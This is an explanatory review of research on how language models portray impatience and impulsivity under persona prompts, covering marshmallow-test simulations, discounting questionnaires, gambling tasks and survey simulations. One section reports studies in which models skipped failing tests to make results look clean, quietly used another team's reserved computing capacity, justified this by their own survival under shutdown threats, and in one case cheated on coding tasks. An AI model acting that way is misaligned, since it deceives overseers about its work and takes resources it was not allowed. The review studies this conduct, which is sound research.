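A child in the marshmallow test has to keep deciding to wait, whereas Janice made only one decision. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) simulated these repeated choices in 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each step, the model was told how many minutes had passed and answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the run with one marshmallow, and lasting 20 minutes earned two.

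The researchers varied four things:

- The persona's age was child, adult, senior or not given.
- The persona craved sweets, liked them, felt neutral about them or had no stated appetite.
- The model either saw what other copies of itself in its group had chosen or played alone.
- The model could put questions to itself before answering. Half of the prompts said it must do this and half said it may.

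This gives 64 combinations, with 300 runs of each. The model ate the marshmallow in 24.1% of runs, and just over half of those runs ended in the first minute.

The paper gives a median time to eat of about 14.8 minutes, which cannot be a true median. Three quarters of the runs never ended in eating, so there was no minute by which half of them had. The figure cannot be the median among the runs that did end in eating either, because most of those ended in the first minute. The restricted mean is more useful, and it also comes to about 14.8 minutes. It is the average time waited, with runs that never ended in eating counted as 19 minutes, the full time the researchers followed them. Those runs account for 14.4 of the 14.8 minutes, so when the model did eat, it had waited only about a minute and a half on average.

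To separate the effects of the four factors, the researchers estimated the hazard, the chance that a model eats in a given minute if it has waited until then. They used odds ratios to compare hazards between conditions. The odds of eating are the probability that the model eats divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. A ratio above 1 means the model was more likely to eat in the first condition.

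The child persona's odds of eating were 66.3 times the adult persona's, but the ratio of their probabilities is smaller and depends on the adult's chance of eating. If the adult had a 0.1% chance of eating in each minute, the child's chance would be about 6.2%, and over 19 minutes about 70% of child personas would eat, compared with 2% of adults. If the adult's chance in some minute were 20%, the child's would be 94%, less than five times as high.

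*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) extended the test to eight models and 84,540 runs. They included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-235B, all well behind the best current models.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for eating, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Odds ratio for eating, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
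| Senior instead of adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes sweets instead of craving them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| No stated appetite instead of craving sweets | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Alone instead of seeing others' choices | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Must question itself instead of may | 1.42 | 1.10 |

The larger experiment is not an independent check, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also one of the eight models and accounted for about a third of the cases of eating that the researchers analysed. Without that model, the effect of the child persona would probably be even smaller.

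The personas caused nearly all of the early eating. When Manakina and colleagues removed the appetite from the prompt, the models waited until the end in more runs. Removing the age instead had a larger effect, and when they removed both, the models got two marshmallows in almost every run. The results of the larger experiment were the same. So these models were very patient by default, as the 2026 models were on the Kirby questionnaire, and became impatient only when they played particular characters.

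### How the effects compare with human behaviour

The child persona's impatience fits preschoolers much better than older children. *Neuropsychological Development of Cool and Hot Executive Functions*, a review of research on children aged 6 to 12, found two studies with marshmallow-like tasks. In both, seven-year-olds already did about as well as the task allowed. Göllner, Ballhausen and colleagues (2018), in *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age*, gave people aged 9 to over 80 a board game with real and imagined rewards, including a choice between one favourite snack now and two in two hours. The children, aged 9 to 14, put off rewards about as often as adults aged 35 to 55. An odds ratio of 66.3 might therefore be realistic for a four-year-old character, but it would badly misrepresent a ten-year-old.

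The exact ratio can't be compared with a human one, because researchers rarely give adults the marshmallow test. Göllner and colleagues point out that many adults don't find sweets very tempting and that the wait is too short to bother them.

Seeing other players had little practical effect. Playing alone reduced Gemini's odds of eating by about a fifth in each minute, but 76.3% of runs lasted to the end when it played alone and 75.4% when it could see the others. Across the eight models, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Other players did affect the explanations: when models could see one another's choices, 5% of those that ate cited the others' behaviour as their reason, and none did when playing alone. In the experiment on promising, children did respond to a partner, but they depended on each other for the reward, unlike these models.

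Gemini's runs lasted to the end 74.1% of the time when it had to question itself and 77.6% when self-questioning was optional. Manakina and colleagues had expected compulsory self-questioning to help the models wait. They suggest that the questions drew attention to the marshmallow. This would match Mischel's finding that children gave in sooner when they thought about how a treat tasted than when they thought about its shape or something else.

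However, the models' explanations don't fit this account well. Among models that ate, those required to question themselves cited craving slightly less often (35.6% compared with 39.4%) and weighed costs and benefits slightly more often. Another possibility is a demand effect: the models may take an instruction to check every decision as a hint that waiting is the wrong answer, much as models seem to have done when Ozer and Nti repeated the Kirby questions.

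### The impatient senior

The senior persona gave in far more readily than the adult one, both in Gemini and across the eight models. Studies of real people mostly find the opposite or no meaningful difference. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Economic Preferences*, combined results from more than 115,000 people and found a correlation of −0.04 between age and discounting. Older people were slightly more patient, but age accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation, and the researchers judged the effect trivial. A common conversion turns this correlation into an odds ratio of roughly 1.2 in favour of older people waiting. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the senior persona's odds ratios of 7.55 and 5.60 are much larger and in the opposite direction.

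Income may explain why age has such a small effect on people's patience. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, asked 596 Americans aged 20 to 80 about imagined sums of $150, $2,500 and $30,000. Older people were more patient, meaning they discounted less steeply, but the correlation with age was only 0.13. Among people aged 35 and over, the researchers found this difference only in those with lower and middle incomes. A plausible reason is that a shortage of money makes younger adults anxious and impatient, while older people cope better with the strain.

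Some evidence does support portraying seniors as impatient. In Göllner and colleagues' study, the oldest group, people over 80, had an average k of about 0.010 on the Kirby questionnaire, four times that of the middle-aged group. However, the study had only 96 participants, and the board game showed no clear age difference. Age may also affect choices about food and money differently. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes a study in which discounting of food fell from early childhood to adolescence and rose again from early to later adulthood. The models were choosing about a marshmallow, so the senior persona's greater impatience could be realistic for food even if it would be wrong for money, but the size of the effect would still be hard to justify.

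Bogdanov and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning given just before each decision to eat, and checked a sample by hand. For child personas, 54% of the explanations were about craving and 12% weighed costs and benefits. For seniors, 19% were about craving and 64% weighed costs and benefits. The senior personas tended to reason that the second marshmallow was not worth the wait. This fits socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people focus more on the present as they feel their remaining time shrinking. The theory predicts steeper discounting in old age, but Bagaïni and colleagues' results go against it. The theory and the popular belief behind it would appear much more often than the data in a model's training text, so a stereotype is the most likely source of the senior personas' impatience. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

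Models similarly separate old characters from everyone else when they write stories. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), researchers asked three models for stories about a younger adult, an older adult or a main character whose age wasn't specified. The characters' median ages were 23, 72 and 30, respectively, and only 6% of those in the unspecified group were between 40 and 59. Models thus tend to make characters fairly young when the prompt gives no age. This may be why giving no age had almost the same effect as "adult" in the eight-model marshmallow test, with an odds ratio of 0.90.

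Stating an age in the prompt does not always change behaviour this much. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) gave simulated shoppers occupations and incomes as well as ages. The seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired, and the elderly shoppers hardly differed from the middle-aged ones. Age may have a larger effect in the marshmallow test because the prompt contains so little else.

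### When the prompt states the behaviour

The appetite results are harder to learn from than the age results because a prompt that says "crave" already instructs the model to play someone who wants the marshmallow. The models often repeated the craving before choosing, as in Manakina and colleagues' example, "I am a 75 years old and I crave sweets." If the model then chooses to eat the marshmallow, it has followed its instructions, which reveals little about what it has learned about craving. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that persona differences "may reflect prompt-induced objectives rather than intrinsic model traits".

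Models in the experiment didn't always follow such an instruction. In one run, Qwen3-235B waited all 20 minutes while playing a child who craved sweets. In another, GPT-4o-mini ate the marshmallow in minute 17 while playing an adult who was neutral about sweets. The models also varied widely in how easily they gave in: GPT-4o-mini accounted for only 15 of the 13,780 classified explanations for eating, and Gemini for 4,545. The same word in a persona prompt can therefore affect models very differently, and a large odds ratio partly measures how strongly a model acts on that prompt.

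Gemini was much less likely to eat when told it was neutral about sweets (0.03 relative to craving) than when the prompt didn't mention appetite (0.19). Comparing "neutral" with "crave" therefore exaggerates how much craving changes Gemini's usual behaviour. For the eight models together, being told they were neutral and being told nothing about appetite gave almost the same result (0.26 and 0.24).

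A better test would require the model to infer the behaviour. The prompt could say that the character has not eaten since breakfast, or it could mention a craving for sweets and then offer a choice about money. People discount different rewards at different rates, so a good portrayal of someone who craves sweets should be more impatient about a marshmallow than about cash. Neither marshmallow experiment included this comparison.

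Age prompts come closer to this, because "you are four" does not mention waiting. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, used them in a task where the expected behaviour is less obvious still. They had Vicuna-13B, a small open model, play a game with two options that paid different amounts on average. It had ten turns to find and use the better one, and the prompt began "If you were a", followed by a person of a given age. On each turn, the model could exploit the option that had paid more so far or explore the one it knew less about. The researchers described its choices with

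P(choosing option 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

where V is the estimated difference in payout between the two options, U is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and Φ converts the total into a probability. A large β₁ means that the model exploits what it knows, and a large β₂ means that it seeks out the less familiar option.

As the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, Vicuna explored less, exploited more and earned more. Its earnings did not change measurably between 20 and 60. Real children also explore more than adults, so the model reproduced a human pattern that the prompt had not described. The younger personas had a higher β₂, which careless play would not explain, because random choices would push both β₁ and β₂ towards zero. Exploring often means giving up a good payout now to learn something useful for later turns, so a child persona does not simply make a model take the best immediate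 reward.

An assigned age can also change how well a model appears to reason. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,296 children aged one to six in false-belief tasks. In a typical task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. The models answered correctly more often as the persona's age rose. In the eight-model marshmallow test, more than half of the child personas' explanations for eating the marshmallow were about wanting it. Confusion about the rules, which might appear if a model were portraying a child who doesn't understand the offer, made up only 1.6% of the explanations for eating across all personas.

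## Models told they are addicted, impulsive or human

Asking a model to play a heroin user is a stricter test of a persona prompt than asking it to play an imaginary four-year-old, because the model can answer the same 27 questions that Kirby, Petry and Bickel gave to real heroin users. The model can then resemble those users in direction, size or pattern. The direction is right if the persona makes the model less patient. The size is right if its discount rate rises about as much as in people and reaches about the same level. The pattern is right if its reasons and mistakes are like theirs. "Human-like" can refer to any of these, and a model that gets the direction right may still get the size and pattern badly wrong.

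### A heroin user on the Kirby questionnaire

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compares two characters, each played by both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. One was the 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The other was 36, had used heroin for about eight years, had a high-school education and was in outpatient treatment with counselling and buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid dependence. The researchers matched these details to Kirby's heroin-using participants.

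The models replied with one word, "now" or "later". They always gave their most probable answer, so repeating a question would not have changed the answer. Each k therefore comes from a single set of 27 answers.

| Who answered | k without heroin use | k with heroin use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 |

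Both models' k rose by nearly the human ratio, but the questionnaire is too coarse for this closeness to mean much. Under the hyperbolic formula, neither model's rise in k would change more than three of the 27 answers. The human ratio compares the averages of two groups of people, whereas a model's ratio could depend on one or two answers.

Qwen3-4B's discount rate was far too low when it played a heroin user. At its k of 0.0041, a reward takes 244 days to lose half its value, compared with 40 days for Kirby's average heroin user. Someone with the model's k would wait 61 days for $75 instead of taking $55 today, while even Kirby's average control would take the $55. The model discounted delayed rewards about a third as steeply as those controls, who used no drugs.

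The two prompts also differ in that only the other character's mentions work and money, while the heroin user's doesn't. A model might infer that the heroin user is poor and needs cash, which would raise k even if the model associated nothing else with addiction. A third character with a heroin habit but the same job and finances as the non-user would have separated the effect of addiction from that of assumed poverty.

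### Raising the later reward until the model switches

The researchers then used a boundary search to find the smallest later reward for which each model would wait. They kept the immediate reward and the delay of each Kirby item fixed and varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one. The next offer was higher if the model took the immediate reward and lower if it chose to wait. Each step halved the remaining range, so 20 steps were enough to find, to the nearest dollar, where the model switched to waiting. The researchers calculated k as they had for the questionnaire items, using the amount at the switch as the later reward. They ran the search with one-word answers and again with brief written reasoning before each answer.

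| Model and character | Reasoning first | Items with a switch, of 27 | Median k | Mean k | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | No | 26 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | No | 24 | 0.033 | 0.088 | 1.249 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | Yes | 10 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | Yes | 3 | 0.117 | 0.226 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | No | 8 | 0.057 | 0.084 | 0.222 |
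| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | No | 9 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | Yes | 12 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | Yes | 13 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.238 |

With one-word answers, Qwen3-4B's median k values seem close to people's in both level and ratio, but they don't describe a consistent preference. The median rose from 0.018 for the ordinary adult to 0.033 for the heroin user, compared with 0.013 and 0.025 in people. A chooser who followed the hyperbolic formula would have the same k on every item, whereas Qwen3-4B's values ran as high as 0.657 for the ordinary adult and 1.249 for the heroin user. The standard questionnaire also gave a much lower k, 0.0025, for the same model playing the same ordinary adult.

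This disorder also occurs in models other than Qwen and without the heroin character. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, in most of the models it covers, choices between smaller sooner and larger later sums did not depend on the delay and the extra money in the orderly way that discounting requires. Some of the models that reason before answering had the same problem.

### Refusing twenty times the money

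With written reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose the immediate money much more persistently. In the role of a heroin user, it switched to the delayed reward on only three items. On one of the others, it preferred $20 today to $400 in a week. That choice implies a k above (20 − 1) / 7, or about 2.7 per day. At that rate, a reward loses half its value in under nine hours. The average k of Kirby's heroin users was less than a hundredth of that.

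The k columns exclude all such refusals, because an item without a switch has no k. The median of 0.117 for this character therefore covers only three items and leaves out the other 24, where Qwen3-4B was often far more impatient.

Most of the extreme impatience appeared once the model wrote out its reasoning, and the heroin persona added to it. When Qwen3-4B reasoned as the ordinary adult, it switched its choice on only ten items, and it took $31 today over $620 in a week. It had earlier turned down $85 in a week partly because of "potential inflation", though ordinary inflation would not matter over seven days. It wrote almost the same sentence about "immediate access" to the money for item after item. In Goli and Singh's experiment, by contrast, reasoning had made GPT-4 more patient.

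### A heroin user who talks about recovery

Qwen3-8B, by contrast, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items when it reasoned as the heroin user. It wrote that waiting "might help me stay focused on my recovery". It also chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, and the reason it gave was that the delay might help with impulse control. Nobody gains anything by waiting nearly four months for the same sum, though real heroin users in treatment may well want to practise self-control.

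An item without a switch can therefore mean either extreme impatience or extreme patience. The researchers treated it as a sign of extreme impatience, which fits Qwen3-4B. But Qwen3-8B waited on 22 original offers and had a switch on only 13 items, so it must have waited for the original sum on at least nine of the items without a switch. The $54 example suggests that it sometimes waited however small the later reward was.

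This character was not always patient. On another item, it chose $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days. It explained the choice by mentioning both buying drugs and avoiding relapse, as if the cash would serve both purposes.

The prompt mentioned counselling and medication, which probably encouraged the talk of recovery. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-8B drew on material about addiction treatment, which often recommends putting off rewards. But Kirby's heroin users were also in treatment, and they still discounted delayed rewards steeply. The model seems to have portrayed what patients ought to do rather than what Kirby's patients did.

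Counsellors noticed something similar when practising with SimPatient, a system described in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) that uses language models to play patients. They found the patients realistic in many ways but mostly motivated and ready to change, and wanted more resistance and ambivalence. The researchers link this to training on human ratings, which tends to make models agreeable. Such training might also explain why Qwen3-8B played a well-behaved patient, but not why the smaller Qwen model did the opposite.

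### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Sometimes the model reasoned in favor of one option and then chose the other. Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user choosing between $14 today and $280 in 19 days, wrote that it would prefer the $14, explained why, and then answered "later".

In the search over $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days, Qwen3-4B wrote at $924 that it preferred $47 today, and it answered "now". At $925, it gave nearly the same reasons for taking the $47 but answered "later". The switch at $925 gives a discount rate k of (925/47 − 1) / 160, or about 0.117. This is the median in the table for Qwen3-4B's heroin user with reasoning, so that median comes from an answer that contradicted the model's reasoning.

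The Qwen models got the pattern of choices wrong even where the direction or size looked right. People also explain their choices poorly and may tick the wrong box when answering quickly, but Kirby's heroin users were consistent in 94% of their answers. A real person who needs the money today would hardly change their mind over one extra dollar after turning down $924. These results come from two small models in one family, so larger models may portray a heroin user much better.

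### Dilemmas for models with human impulses

Some persona prompts ask for human weaknesses without naming a group. Ozer and Nti gave their seven models short work dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. Some shortcuts broke the rules, for example by marking a failing software test as skipped so that the results looked clean. Others harmed someone else, for example by quietly using computing capacity that another team had reserved. The models answered as themselves in half of the conversations, and in the other half the prompt told them to assume human-like impulses, including stress, frustration and a drive for self-preservation.

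These dilemmas measure willingness to cut corners, not patience. Ozer and Nti connect the two through a theory in criminology that people with low self-control prefer quick, easy rewards and neglect long-term consequences. In the first version of the dilemmas, the models took a shortcut in only 2 of 136 answers, so the researchers replaced the shortcuts with more ambiguous ones.

The models took the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves and in 64 of 700 (9%) when they assumed human impulses. Nearly all of these answers came from DeepSeek and Qwen, which took it in almost a third of their dilemmas with human impulses. The 9% rate is therefore well below theirs and well above that of the other five models. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.6 and Kimi never took a shortcut in 200 dilemmas each, and Gemini took two.

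The researchers also varied the pressure across five levels: none, a tight deadline, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat to shut the model down. Among the answers with human impulses, each increase in level raised the odds of a shortcut by 40%. DeepSeek took the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under the threat of shutdown, with 20 conversations at each level.

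Greater impatience did not come with a greater willingness to take shortcuts. A sentence about pressure had raised Claude Opus's k, the measure of impatience on the Kirby questionnaire, yet Claude Opus never took a shortcut, even under the threat of shutdown. According to the criminological theory, impatience and shortcut-taking in people are signs of one underlying trait. Either Claude Opus has no counterpart to that trait, or the dilemmas are too easy to recognise as questions about honesty.

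### The excuses that models gave

Ozer and Nti examined the written answers for techniques of neutralization, the excuses that offenders use to set aside rules they otherwise accept. Two language models labeled the excuses without being shown how much pressure each conversation had involved, and a doctoral student checked a sample and settled the disagreements. Among the three models that ever took a shortcut, the answers that took one contained an average of 3.23 kinds of excuse, compared with 0.02 in honest answers.

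| Excuse | Share of shortcut answers |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | 98% |
| Claiming necessity | 94% |
| Promising to put it right later | 44% |
| Denying that anyone was harmed | 44% |
| Blaming whoever set the rule or checks the work | 31% |

For instance, DeepSeek borrowed the other team's computing capacity because a one-day delay "seems minor compared to my own survival". Qwen skipped a failing test with the words "It's one rare edge case. I'll fix it later."

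These sound much like human excuses, but the prompt had told the models to assume a drive for self-preservation, so an appeal to survival largely repeats the instruction. The contrast with honest answers is also less surprising than it looks, because someone who refuses a shortcut has nothing to excuse. The promise to fix the test later is better evidence that models have learned how people justify themselves, since neither stress nor self-preservation implies it.

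The models also gave different reasons for refusing. When told it had human impulses, GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons in 88 of its 100 refusals and never relied on the risk of getting caught. DeepSeek relied mainly on that risk or on damage to its own standing in 17 refusals, and Qwen did so in 36. These results don't establish how a model will behave at work, and GPT-5.6 later cheated on most of Ozer and Nti's coding tasks.

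No people answered the dilemmas, so we can't compare the size of the effect with a human rate. An ordinary employee under stress might skip the failing test far more often than 9% of the time, or hardly ever. But the instruction did move two model families in the direction most people would expect.

### When the prompt gives away the answer

Ozer and Nti's early candy trial shows that a shift in the expected direction can be weak evidence of human-like impulsivity. They asked several chat services to choose between one candy now and three in two days. In all 13 conversations that answered the question, the model chose three candies. The researchers then told the models that they were under pressure and did not want to wait, and all 13 switched to one candy now.

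The prompt had stated the preference, as had the marshmallow prompts that mentioned a craving, so Ozer and Nti did not count the switch as a finding. The explanations were slightly more informative, because every model gave the situation as the reason, as people often do. One wrote that "pressure changes the math", though the number of candies and the wait had not changed.

Some of the chat services also kept a memory of earlier conversations with the same researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked whether the questions were related to the researcher's paper on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. Ozer and Nti left memory out of their main experiment because a model that can guess the study's purpose can also guess which answers would interest the researcher.

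In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a slot machine for up to 50 rounds as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor character played 37.4 rounds on average and the rich one 1.1. But the prompt gave the rich character $10,000 and told it to "avoid unnecessary risk", while the poor one got $50 and was told to "take calculated risks". The results therefore don't show whether the poor character played longer because GPT-4.1 associates poverty with gambling or because the prompt told it to take risks.

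Dubedy correctly argues that the prompts did not say how long to play or how to describe each decision, but the portrayal looks least convincing in those details. As the poor character, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimate of the risk from the first round to the last. Across all three characters, it rated the fairness of a machine that paid out half the time at 60 out of 100, and that of a machine that paid out 35% of the time at 54. In 302 rounds on the 35% machine, the poor character called its mood cautious and its strategy risk-seeking. Real gamblers also misjudge machines, but no people played this game, so we can't tell whether they would make the same mistakes.

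A goal alone may produce some of the behaviour that a researcher might attribute to a character. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), adding a goal to a slot-machine prompt led all six models to write more about chasing losses. In some answers, the model adopted a new goal of recovering the original stake and used it to justify a much larger bet. People with gambling problems do this too, and a persona prompt that includes a financial goal could produce the same behaviour even if the model had learned nothing about the group it was portraying.

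### Present-oriented and future-oriented prompts

Other researchers have told models how patient to be, to see how much their choices would change. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* covers twelve models and twelve prompts, including "you need to be future-oriented" and a "present-oriented" version. The models answered eight questions that offered either 20 cents in four weeks or a sum in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 over the series. They named the question at which they would start choosing the later payment.

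From the answer, the researchers calculated a discount factor, the share of a reward's value that survives the three extra weeks. A model that waits as soon as the sooner sum drops to 19 cents has a discount factor of 19/20, or 0.95. The lowest possible value was 0.62. They then defined manipulability as

average discount factor with the future-oriented prompt − average discount factor with the present-oriented prompt

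which can be at most 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33.

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to this maximum. Most of the other models barely changed, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma always gave the same answer, whatever the prompt, while the small Llama model's answers varied widely even for the same prompt. So a model may not act impatient even when told to.

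A higher manipulability score doesn't necessarily make a model more humanlike. Applying the hyperbolic formula to the same two dates gives Kirby's controls a discount factor of about 0.80 and the heroin users about 0.69, a difference of 0.11. A manipulability of 0.33 is three times that difference. The comparison is rough, because people discount small sums more steeply than large ones and Kirby did not offer sums as small as cents. Manipulability measures how strongly a model follows an instruction about patience, and a faithful portrayal of a person would often need a smaller change.

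The less direct prompts are better evidence of what the models associate with people. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient as a finance minister and less patient during an imagined disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future. The disaster prompt also told them to forget that they were AI models and simulate a human being, so the disaster, the instruction to act human, or both could have made them less patient. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference in any of the twelve models.

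The abstract mentions a benchmark against a sample of human decision-makers, but the paper reports no human results and leaves comparison with human behaviour to future research. The claim that the disaster prompt produced human-like impatience is therefore based on the direction of the change and on earlier studies of people under time pressure.

The models' explanations suggest that some of their resemblance to people came from trying to give humanlike answers. The DeepSeek model that had denied having personal preferences gave question 7 as its switching point in one conversation and question 5 in another. It called both answers plausible for a person and mentioned David Laibson's research. It also described the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is 43%. If the explanation is accurate, the model was aiming for an answer that would pass as human, and its switching point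 reflects its knowledge of the research rather than a wish for money.

### Taking the impulsiveness from patients' data

Another approach is to copy the impulsive behaviour from real people and give the language model a smaller role. *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a person draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more immediately but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less but make money overall. The study used the recorded choices of 350 people, including 38 amphetamine users and 43 heroin users.

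The core of BioLLMAgent is a learning model, a set of equations for how a person's opinion of each deck changes with every win and loss. After each draw, the deck's expected value changes by

A × (X − old expected value)

where X is the money won or lost and A is the learning rate. The learning model has separate rates for gains and losses, so it can describe someone who learns quickly from wins and slowly from losses and keeps returning to the tempting decks. It also tracks how often each deck wins and how strongly the person tends to repeat a choice. Zuo and colleagues estimated these quantities from the human choices, so the habits of the drug users were in the numbers before the language model took part.

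The language model supplied its own preference among the decks, and the two were combined as

combined value = 0.75 × value from the learning model + 0.25 × value from the language model

In the basic version, the researchers told the language model to choose evenly among the decks. Perfectly even preferences add the same amount to each deck, so they can't change which one looks best. They only weaken the learning model's preferences by a quarter, which makes the choices slightly more random.

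For the heroin users, the results of the combined system with GPT-4o correlated at 0.954 with those of the learning model alone. This high correlation follows almost directly from the design. It shows that the language model did little to disturb the addicted pattern, but it doesn't show that the language model could produce one.

In another version, the prompt gave the language model principles from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as resisting the attraction of large payoffs. The simulated players then drew more often from the better decks, and the change was largest for the simulated drug users. So the language model restrained the impulsiveness that came from the learning model. Zuo and colleagues present this as a way to generate hypotheses, not as evidence that therapy works.

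Smaller language models struggled to choose evenly among the four decks even when instructed to. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, put all its probability on a single deck without the instruction and nearly all with it. The instruction also hardly changed the choices of Gemma 3, with 27 billion. A model that can't spread its choices over four decks on request is unlikely to reproduce the subtler mix of good and bad draws that a heroin user makes.

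Zuo and colleagues did not test a language model playing an addicted gambler without the learning model, so they have not shown that a persona prompt would fail. Their method does suggest that such a prompt lacks specific parameters. "You have used heroin for eight years" implies which way a model's choices should shift, but it contains no learning rates or discount rates, so the model has to fill them in from its training data. When the researchers adapted BioLLMAgent to delay discounting, they took the discount rates from published human studies.

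## Whether simulated groups and individuals match real people

A model can use stereotypes alone to correctly portray a heroin user or a four-year-old as more impatient than most adults. Ordinary people are harder to simulate because there is no obvious stereotype about how patient, for example, a 52-year-old woman in northern Spain is. Researchers have asked language models to answer surveys as such people, using personas that range from four or five facts about a person to hundreds of that person's earlier answers. Several of these studies cover patience, but some of the most careful work on individuals is about other topics.

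### Matching an average, a spread and a person

Suppose four people each say how much money today would be worth as much to them as $100 in a year. The table gives their answers and three simulations of them.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | $20 | $40 | $80 | $100 | $60 |
| Identical simulation | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Reversed simulation | $100 | $80 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
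| Squeezed simulation | $50 | $55 | $65 | $70 | $60 |

All three simulations get the average exactly right. The identical one contains no impatient person. The reversed one has the right spread, but it misses each person by $60 on average, twice the error from giving everyone $60. The squeezed one puts the four people in the right order, and its answers correlate perfectly with the real ones, but it shows Ana as only a little less patient than Dev.

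A matching average shows that a model can estimate roughly how patient a population is. But impulsivity varies from person to person, so a claim that models reproduce it needs more evidence. The simulated group must include people as impatient as the most impatient real ones, and those people must correspond to the real people who are impatient. Each simulated person must also answer similarly when asked again, because otherwise they have no stable trait to compare with the human one.

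### A simulated respondent for every real one

The largest test of this kind copies the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience, risk taking, trust and three other preferences in 80,000 people across 76 countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2017) found that these preferences differed greatly between countries but even more within them, so a simulation that gives everyone in a country similar answers loses most of the variation.

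*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes the virtual version, which covered about 70,000 of the same respondents in 74 countries and 42 languages. For each respondent, the researchers wrote a prompt that gave the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill, and told the model it was taking a survey. They left out Morocco and Cambodia because of language problems and unusable answers.

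Seven models produced eight sets of answers, because GPT-4o-mini answered the survey once in the local languages and once in English. The others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, all now well behind the best models.

Two kinds of question measured patience. One was a series of five choices between money today and money in 12 months, assuming no inflation, with each offer depending on the previous answer. The other asked how willing the person was to give up something today to benefit more later, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model received one question at a time, with no record of its earlier answers.

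Combining self-ratings with behavioural measures makes the human benchmark less clear than it looks. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, found that the two capture different aspects of a preference. A model could therefore match how patient people say they are and still get their choices about money wrong.

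Within countries, the simulated answers were weakly related to the real ones. Predicted and surveyed patience correlated positively in 97% of countries, averaged over the eight sets of answers, compared with about 50% expected by chance. But when the researchers compared people in the same country, a one-unit rise in predicted patience went with a rise of only 0.09 units in surveyed patience. This fell to 0.02 after they also accounted for gender, age and cognitive skill.

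The drop is unsurprising, because the prompt contained little else. Two women of the same age and region, with the same view of their own abilities, get identical prompts even if one has savings and the other has debts, so no model could tell them apart. The more informative test is whether the models' answers vary with the few facts in the prompt as real people's answers do. The table shows two of those facts and the relation between a country's average patience and its income per person.

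| Who answered | Women's patience relative to men's | Change in patience per step of self-rated maths skill | Correlation of country's patience with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in English | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.11 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
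| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.06 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.14 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

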